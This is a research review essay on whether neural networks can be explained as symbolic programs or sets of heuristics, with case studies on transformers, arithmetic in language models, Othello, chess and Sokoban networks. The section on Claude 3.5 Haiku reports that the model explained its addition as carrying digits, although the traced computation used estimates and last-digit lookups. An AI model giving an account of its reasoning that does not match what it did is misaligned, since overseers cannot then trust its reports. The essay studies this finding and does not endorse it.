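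Generalising doesn't guarantee a short program either. Extraction failed for five languages even though their models scored 100% at every length. Those models relied on the division in layer normalisation. The researchers also trained ten models per task from different random weights. On the task of copying lists with no repeated pair of neighbours, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. On another task, two yielded programs though none generalised. Huang and colleagues regard most failures as discoveries about the models rather than faults in the method. This is reasonable where a model has learned a patchwork of special cases, but a failed extraction doesn't show whether a model has no short program or has one that is short only in another programming language.

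Some successful programs also need interpretation by hand. One model learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers, and then applies an operation that matched nothing in the library. Huang and colleagues fed this operation sample values and found that it allows another opening bracket only while the openings outnumber the closings by less than four times the number of start markers. Each string has one start marker, so this correctly limits the depth to four. The comparison also works for strings of any length, because all the shares shrink together.

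### A program for every attention head

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead write approximate programs for individual attention heads in language models. They record where a head attends in simple children's stories and give a summary to another language model, which writes a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. That second model revises the function once, after seeing its best and worst predictions. The final library has one program for each of the 1,664 heads in the four models studied, and it cost about $150 to produce.

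Overlap measures how well a program fits a head. It is the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the smaller of their two attention weights, divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one token and 0.2 on another, and the program puts all of its attention on the first, the overlap is (0.8 + 0) / (1 + 0.2), or 67%. A program written for one head may fit another head better than that head's own program, so each head is assigned the best-fitting program in the whole library.

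| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 144 | clearly lower than the rest | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama 3B | 672 | 79% | – | – |

The percentages are averages over heads, and the main text and appendix give conflicting figures for the best program. The main text also reports that choosing from the whole library raises the average by 15 percentage points for GPT-2 and 39 for TinyLlama. Those gains match the appendix, so its lower averages seem more reliable. They also fit better with the abstract, which gives a median overlap of up to 70% for the three models other than BERT. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs rather than 1,664. Many heads share a best program, so the smaller number may count only the programs in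 use, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

To check whether the programs reproduce what the heads do, Hayes and colleagues substituted them for the real attention patterns while the models ran, starting with the best-fitting heads. They measured the change in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. According to the abstract, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by "as low as" 16% on average, a phrase that suggests a best case. An increase of 16% would turn a perplexity of 10 into 11.6. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, the models lost little accuracy with 30 to 40% of their heads replaced.

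However, many of these heads do so little that the models hardly need them. The best-fitting programs often just attend to the first token, where heads tend to put unneeded attention. In TinyLlama, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods gave almost the same results for up to about a third of TinyLlama's heads and about half of GPT-2's. Beyond those points, programs did better than switching heads off, and for perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama they did better at every level. So some programs reproduce useful functions of the heads, but the share of heads replaced greatly overstates how much of the models' skill the programs explain.

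For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own. This may mean that many heads do similar things, but it also means that the language model's analysis of a particular head was usually poor and that the quality of the fits depended mostly on the search through the library.

Even a perfect program of this kind would specify only which tokens a head attends to. The information the head moves would still be a vector computed from the model's weights, and the MLP layers would be unchanged. The programs can also call spaCy, a software library whose standard English parser is itself a trained neural network, so a readable line such as "attend to the subject of the verb" may depend on a second, unexplained network.

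### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can design a network to be easy to read as a program, instead of searching an ordinary network for one. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer, which builds on earlier work by Friedman and colleagues. Each part of an ordinary transformer adds its result to a shared vector, where results can overlap, but the Discrete Transformer stores each result as a single number in its own place. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes two numbers as input. Early in training, the network can blend several choices of input, but training gradually restricts it to one.

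A program can then be assembled piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues check whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and they use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP. In one task, the network had to decide whether exactly one of the last two inputs was 1. The raw program was full of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but simplified to

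y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

where x1 and x2 are the two inputs. This is the function that the three-line network computes when its inputs are 0 or 1. Elsewhere they differ: at (0.6, 0.6), the formula gives 0.48 and the three-line network gives 0.8.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. The method did worst on dividing by three, with 67% accuracy, and on simulating magnetic motion, with 2%. Zhang and colleagues had also left out tasks whose rules can't be written with their set of mathematical operators. The architecture partly determines which program emerges. The network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but when the researchers removed its MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number by attention instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives up expressive power for readability, and that tasks which combine information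 from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a less restrictive design on real computer code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers to predict the next token in Python programs, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

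One task is to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text ends, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could describe all of them. Removing the circuit from the model badly damaged performance on the task.

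Another circuit closes lists with one bracket or two, depending on whether a list is inside another. One attention head averages a signal from all the opening brackets so far, and a second tests whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that nobody had observed is much better evidence for an account than reproducing the behaviour used to find it. The small bracket model that Huang and colleagues decompiled also uses an average but avoids this mistake, because it compares the brackets with the start marker, which the extra tokens dilute equally.

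These results came from three circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The explanation of the bracket circuit also leaves out hundreds of connections between its parts and the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining weights one at a time doesn't produce a program.

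For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, in training and in use, the same range a forum contributor gave in the first section. They haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

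Researchers have begun to use sparse models as translations of dense ones. They train the two together, with maps that convert the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. The experiments cover two edits to one four-layer model, so they show that the approach can work but not how much of a dense model it could translate.

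### Does a network encode symbolic interactions?

Some researchers claim that ordinary networks already encode a small set of symbolic concepts, which a formula can extract without any special training. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examine this claim, which came from their own research group. Their example is the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone, so a network that understands the phrase must respond to the combination. They call the effect of such a combination an interaction. For a set S of inputs, it is

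I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of inputs in each set, and v(T) is the network's output when only the inputs in T keep their values. The others take a neutral value, called the baseline. For two inputs, the interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither.

For the three-line network at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, the output is 0 with neither input, 1 with either alone and 0 with both. Each input has an effect of 1, and their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The two effects and the interaction add up to the network's output, 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The interaction equals the contribution of the carry unit h2.

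This apparent discovery about the network's workings depends on the choice of baseline. For data in tables, Li and Zhang use each variable's average as the baseline, which would be 0.5 here if 0 and 1 were equally common. The output is then 1 with neither input, 0.5 with either alone and 0 with both. The interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, so the same network at the same input appears to have no interaction.

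The formula defines the effects so that they add up to the output for any function. Li and Zhang recognise that the interactions could therefore be a mathematical transformation with no deeper meaning, so they looked for further evidence. They found that only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had a noticeable strength, with the threshold set at 5% of the strongest. In most of their tasks, the same interactions also appeared across different inputs and in separately trained networks, and they tended to favour the same answer each time.

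Ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so 20 to 80 is a small share, though still a lot to read for a single prediction. People supplied the names of the inputs. In an experiment with three-dimensional shapes, the network received about 2,500 points, which the researchers grouped into eight to ten parts already labelled in the dataset, such as a motorbike's seat and front wheel.

The recurring interactions are good evidence that a network's outputs follow regular patterns, which a few dozen combinations can summarise for a given input. But the formula uses only outputs, so the interactions are not evidence that the network contains those combinations as symbols. A lookup table with the same outputs as the three-line network would have the same interactions, even though it computes neither a sum nor a carry.

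## Do language models follow rules or many small heuristics?

The rules of arithmetic and board games are exact and familiar, so researchers can compare them with the method a network has learned. A language model that adds correctly might follow one procedure for every sum, or it might rely on heuristics, narrow rules that each help with some inputs and cover the task only together. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models judge which quantity is larger, defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. For addition, one such cue is that two odd numbers have an even sum, which eliminates half of the candidates but doesn't identify the correct one.

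### Thousands of neurons for four operations

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focuses on Llama 3 8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so never receives the separate digits that a child would subtract column by column.

Researchers used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they held every other part of the model at its average activation, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. They measured performance by the right answer's score relative to the highest score, as a stand-in for accuracy. Only about 200 neurons in each of these MLP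 layers, or 1.5%, were necessary for high performance on this measure.

Many of those neurons respond to a pattern a person can recognise. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a certain remainder, when its digits fit a pattern, or when the two operands are identical. Some neurons used in division promote a small set of results.

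A simplified example shows how such neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose three neurons are active for 226 − 68. The first adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, the second does the same for 140 to 165, and the third for numbers ending in 8. The right answer, 158, scores 3, and no other number scores more than 2. Without the third neuron, all 16 numbers from 150 to 165 would tie.

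Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. The criterion was loose, since a neuron qualified if a little over 60% of the relevant prompts fitted the pattern. But the labels also helped predict which prompts the model would get wrong when neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

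In a sample of 100 prompts, the ones the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes where too few heuristics applied. On the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, because some didn't respond when they should have or promoted the answer only weakly. The heuristics developed gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign of an earlier method that they replaced. In the small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, a general method replaced memorised answers.

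### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and found something closer to a single algorithm. They examined sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number *a* approximately as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

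The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each of the four periods T adds two entries that trace a circle, making nine entries in all. The matrix C converts them into the model's activations. With only one circle, the numbers would lie along an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, much as small networks do in modular addition.

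| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circle with period 100 nearly determines the answer, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could cause a mistake. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10.

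To test the representation, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the values predicted by the helix formula. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

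Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted formulas preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other models, and the researchers acknowledge that turning circles may be one of several methods a model uses.

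The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose input follows cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) responds most strongly when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the sum's position on a circle. The accounts differ over how systematic such neurons are. Adding by rotation around a circle works equally well for every final digit, whereas separate heuristics could work well for sums ending in 5 and badly for sums ending in 7. The unreliable neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found suggest that the models don't carry out the rotation exactly, even where circles supply much of the information.

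### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper uses attribution graphs, a method introduced in its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues).

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a more readable substitute for the MLP layers. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" to represent whatever the substitute gets wrong. The attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output. The researchers remove the weaker connections, group similar features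 by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. On the first, features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

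This method avoids carrying. The last digit restricts the answer to 85, 95, 105 and so on, and the answer is whichever of these is closest to the rough estimate. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, so longer numbers need an estimate that is more precise relative to their size. Carrying requires no estimate and repeats the same step for each column. The two methods should also lead to different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and can only make that mistake when there is something to carry. A poor estimate could make the answer ten too high or ten too low, even in a sum without a carry.

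The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helped it predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. So the model has a reusable rule for part of the calculation and hasn't just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

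The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the earlier graph. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which teaches a model to imitate the explanations in its training data but doesn't require them to match the calculations it has learned to perform.

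### Does the method create the lookup tables?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other groups have since reproduced some of the findings. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) announced a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. As in Haiku, features for Texas become active before features for Austin, while other paths lead straight from Dallas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using ordinary neurons instead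 of a trained substitute and got similar results.

However, the joint report also gives a reason to doubt the lookup tables. The substitute model is trained to preserve information with few active features, but not to preserve geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure such as the helix into many separate features. Attribution graphs for addition show table entries but not the helix. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph for 57 + 39 doesn't show how the model adds numbers in general.

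Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, saw something similar in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how this model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* also reports features relevant to this task, but some were much narrower. One affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11. Another favoured small numbers when the starting year's last two digits were below 27, which is often wrong for this task. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner result.

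The tools may therefore make models look more like collections of small heuristics than they are. This objection is weaker against Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the models' own neurons, although they looked for types of heuristic that people had chosen.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the state of a whole domain from sequences alone by training a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers didn't give the network a board or the rules. After training on random legal games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

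Li and colleagues used a probe to read the board from the network's activations, and it misclassified 1.7% of squares. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with a different colour. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game.

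The first successful probes were nonlinear, because linear ones had done badly at telling black discs from white. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is how the network records them. The network predicts moves for both sides, so this is a more convenient variable than colour. The first researchers had used a familiar concept, colour, that was only close to the right one.

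A 2024 LessWrong post examined how the network works out the state of the board, and described many separate rules, each about a small group of squares. One such rule might be that if someone has just played on a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, a particular disc has changed colour. So the network contains a representation of the board that people can read, but it appears to update that representation with many local rules. Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics could be enough to predict legal Othello moves reliably, but they find the use of heuristics in arithmetic more surprising, because no single heuristic is likely to cover every result.

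### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned a consistent model of its domain. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always suggested a turn legal at the current intersection, and probes could usually recover the taxi's location from the activations.

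When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct street map should allow the same continuations after both. A network trained on the shortest routes did this for only about one pair of routes in ten. The map that researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. Unexpected detours revealed the problem, because when they replaced about 1% of the network's chosen turns, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

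A network trained on random journeys did much better, passing the test for about half of the pairs and coping well with detours. Similarly, Othello-GPT was nearly perfect on this test when trained on random games but did badly when trained on championship games. Expert games and shortest routes cover a narrower set of situations, so rules that work only in those situations cause few errors during training. Random data made such shortcuts less useful, although neither kind of network had to learn the whole domain to predict well.

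In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using this law, it should have adapted easily. But it predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas that symbolic regression fitted to its predictions were complicated and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

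This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but it doesn't show that the network had only a collection of heuristics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and a network that fitted an ellipse to earlier positions could predict later ones without representing any force. Such a network could still be explained in short symbolic terms, though not by Newton's law.

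### Is a set of heuristics a symbolic account?

Each heuristic is symbolic by any ordinary standard. It can be written as a rule with named variables, such as "if the result lies between 150 and 180, favour those numbers", and a researcher can test it by switching off the corresponding neuron. Herbert Simon thought of a chess master's intuition in much the same way, as tens of thousands of patterns paired with moves. If a symbolic account only needed rules that people can state, the heuristics for arithmetic would qualify.

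A reader can't predict the model's answer from a list of these rules alone, because the answer depends on how strongly each neuron responds. In the simplified subtraction, the answer was 158 only because all three neurons were active. With thousands of neurons, predicting the answer would require adding up all their contributions, which is close to running the network. Carrying, by contrast, explains why any sum comes out right, including sums nobody has written down before, because each column needs only two digits and a carry.

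Even a network that followed one rule perfectly might have to spread it over many neurons, each handling some of the cases, because an MLP layer has no loops. The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't show whether a network follows a rule or many heuristics. In the modular addition network, 433 neurons shared the computation, but a single type of formula described them all. A set of heuristics is a good explanation when a short rule generates the whole set with few gaps. The helix is the best candidate for such a rule in addition, and the fitted formulas' 75% is a rough indication of how much it still leaves out.

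The gaps matter in practice because they determine where a model fails. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three forms. The model answered 97% correctly as Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% as word problems. A calculator's accuracy would not depend on how the problem was written, but a model could also have a perfect multiplication rule and still read word problems poorly.

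Naganna and colleagues found that the three forms share many important neurons. When the model succeeded in one form but failed on the same numbers in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful case into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the neurons lie in the layers where the answer emerges, so the copied activations may largely have supplied the finished answer. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three forms, although the partial overlap was much greater. The forms evidently share neurons, but the evidence that they use them in the same way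 is weaker.

None of the arithmetic studies described here tested a model newer than the Llama 3 models from 2024, which Naganna and colleagues used in a paper published in July 2026. The studies also concern answers that a model produces in a single forward pass, whereas many current models work through long calculations in a chain of thought or run a program. A model that writes out each column can follow the carrying rule for numbers of any length, even if it finds each one-digit sum by heuristics.

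## Can a game-playing network's intuition be put into words?

There is no usable rule for choosing a good move in chess or Go, as there is for adding two numbers. Strong players call much of their skill intuition, and Dreyfus and Simon both used chess masters as examples of experts who can't state what they know. Programs built around neural networks now beat the best human players at both games. Explaining what these networks have learned would put into words a skill that human experts can only partly describe.

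### Playing without search

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value, which forecasts the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, tries sequences of moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and spends more time on the sequences that look best. In training, the policy learns to predict which moves the search will favour, and the value learns to predict the result. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program of the same kind.

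Without the search, only the network's immediate response to a position remains. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how strong that response is. They also trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search, gives to each move. This transformer needs one forward pass per legal move, about 30 in a typical position, whereas Leela's policy needs only one. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs.

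| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| New transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | 2935 | 100% |

By the usual rating formula, Leela's policy alone would score about 4% against Leela with search, but it is still a strong player. In fast games on the website Lichess, the new transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The transformer can't have memorised the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data.

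Newer networks are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) attributes grandmaster strength to the policy of BT4, a later Leela network. Using one forward pass per move, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but this is weak support for the claim because such a player is well below a grandmaster. These programs are clearly superhuman when they use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a list that ranks programs against one another.

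A network's judgement can also matter where calculation fails. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but drew by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish still rated its own position as almost certainly winning after searching 11 billion positions, and continued to for over 100 moves. Leela was searching too, so the draw wasn't due to its network alone.

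### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. They took some definitions from the code of Stockfish 8, which scores features of a position such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every depth of the network and at many points in its training.

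Many concepts were hard to read from the network with probes until about 32,000 steps into its million-step training, when the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The same probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict the network's value output from the pieces alone:

value ≈ tanh(w1·pawns + w2·knights + w3·bishops + w4·rooks + w5·queens + b)

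Each name stands for the player's lead in that type of piece, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. When the researchers used broader concepts instead, material (the total worth of the pieces) mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

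Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached a similar conclusion by watching games between versions of the network before he had seen the other results. In his view, the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, the one from step 32,000 had a solid grasp, and the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. This agreement makes it more likely that the probes tracked something that affects play, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test this causally by changing activations to see whether the network would choose different moves.

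The human concepts also fitted the network less well in some places. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder as AlphaZero improved further. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers either choose the move or compute something outside the list of concepts. When the researchers broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

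A description of one trained network's preferences also would not necessarily fit another network. In one standard opening, many experts consider two replies for Black equally good. Networks from two training runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, while networks from two other runs gave it less than 8%.

McGrath and colleagues recovered a set of human concepts that approximately describe information in the network, mostly in its first half. In all 12 positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. They suggest that the network was already taking the capture into account, which would require a minimal form of look-ahead.

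### Leela's next move but one

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for look-ahead directly. One of its puzzles is solved in three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. White puts a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela receives only the starting position. If it finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook's future move to h4.

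Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can change its activations one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, replacing activations on each puzzle with those from a slightly altered version, such as one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, to target what Leela did that the weaker network couldn't.

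In the tenth of the 15 layers, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that had no obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect.

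Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move brings a rook to h4, a "rook head" can pass on information about what a rook there would attack. Blocking that information in the heads for the right type of piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

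These tests agree well, and two of them are interventions, so I think they establish that Leela sometimes uses information about future moves. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, which reduced 900,000 puzzles to 22,500. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

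Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves and alternative lines. Changing activations on the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes recovered some information about the seventh move, but not reliably. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, changing activations on the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which is evidence that it considers more than one line. But the mechanism varied a good deal between puzzles. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

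Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network has dropped the right move by the end of the forward pass. It concludes that learned priors, or general preferences for certain moves, can override look-ahead. A complete account of Leela would therefore also need to describe those preferences and specify when they take precedence. Researchers have recovered part of a procedure from Leela, but a reader couldn't follow it to predict the network's next move.

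### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. They trained probes on the network's internal representations to read which way the player would later push a box off each square. When they changed these representations, the network acted on the altered plan. They compared its method to a bidirectional search, which extends paths from both the boxes and their destinations.

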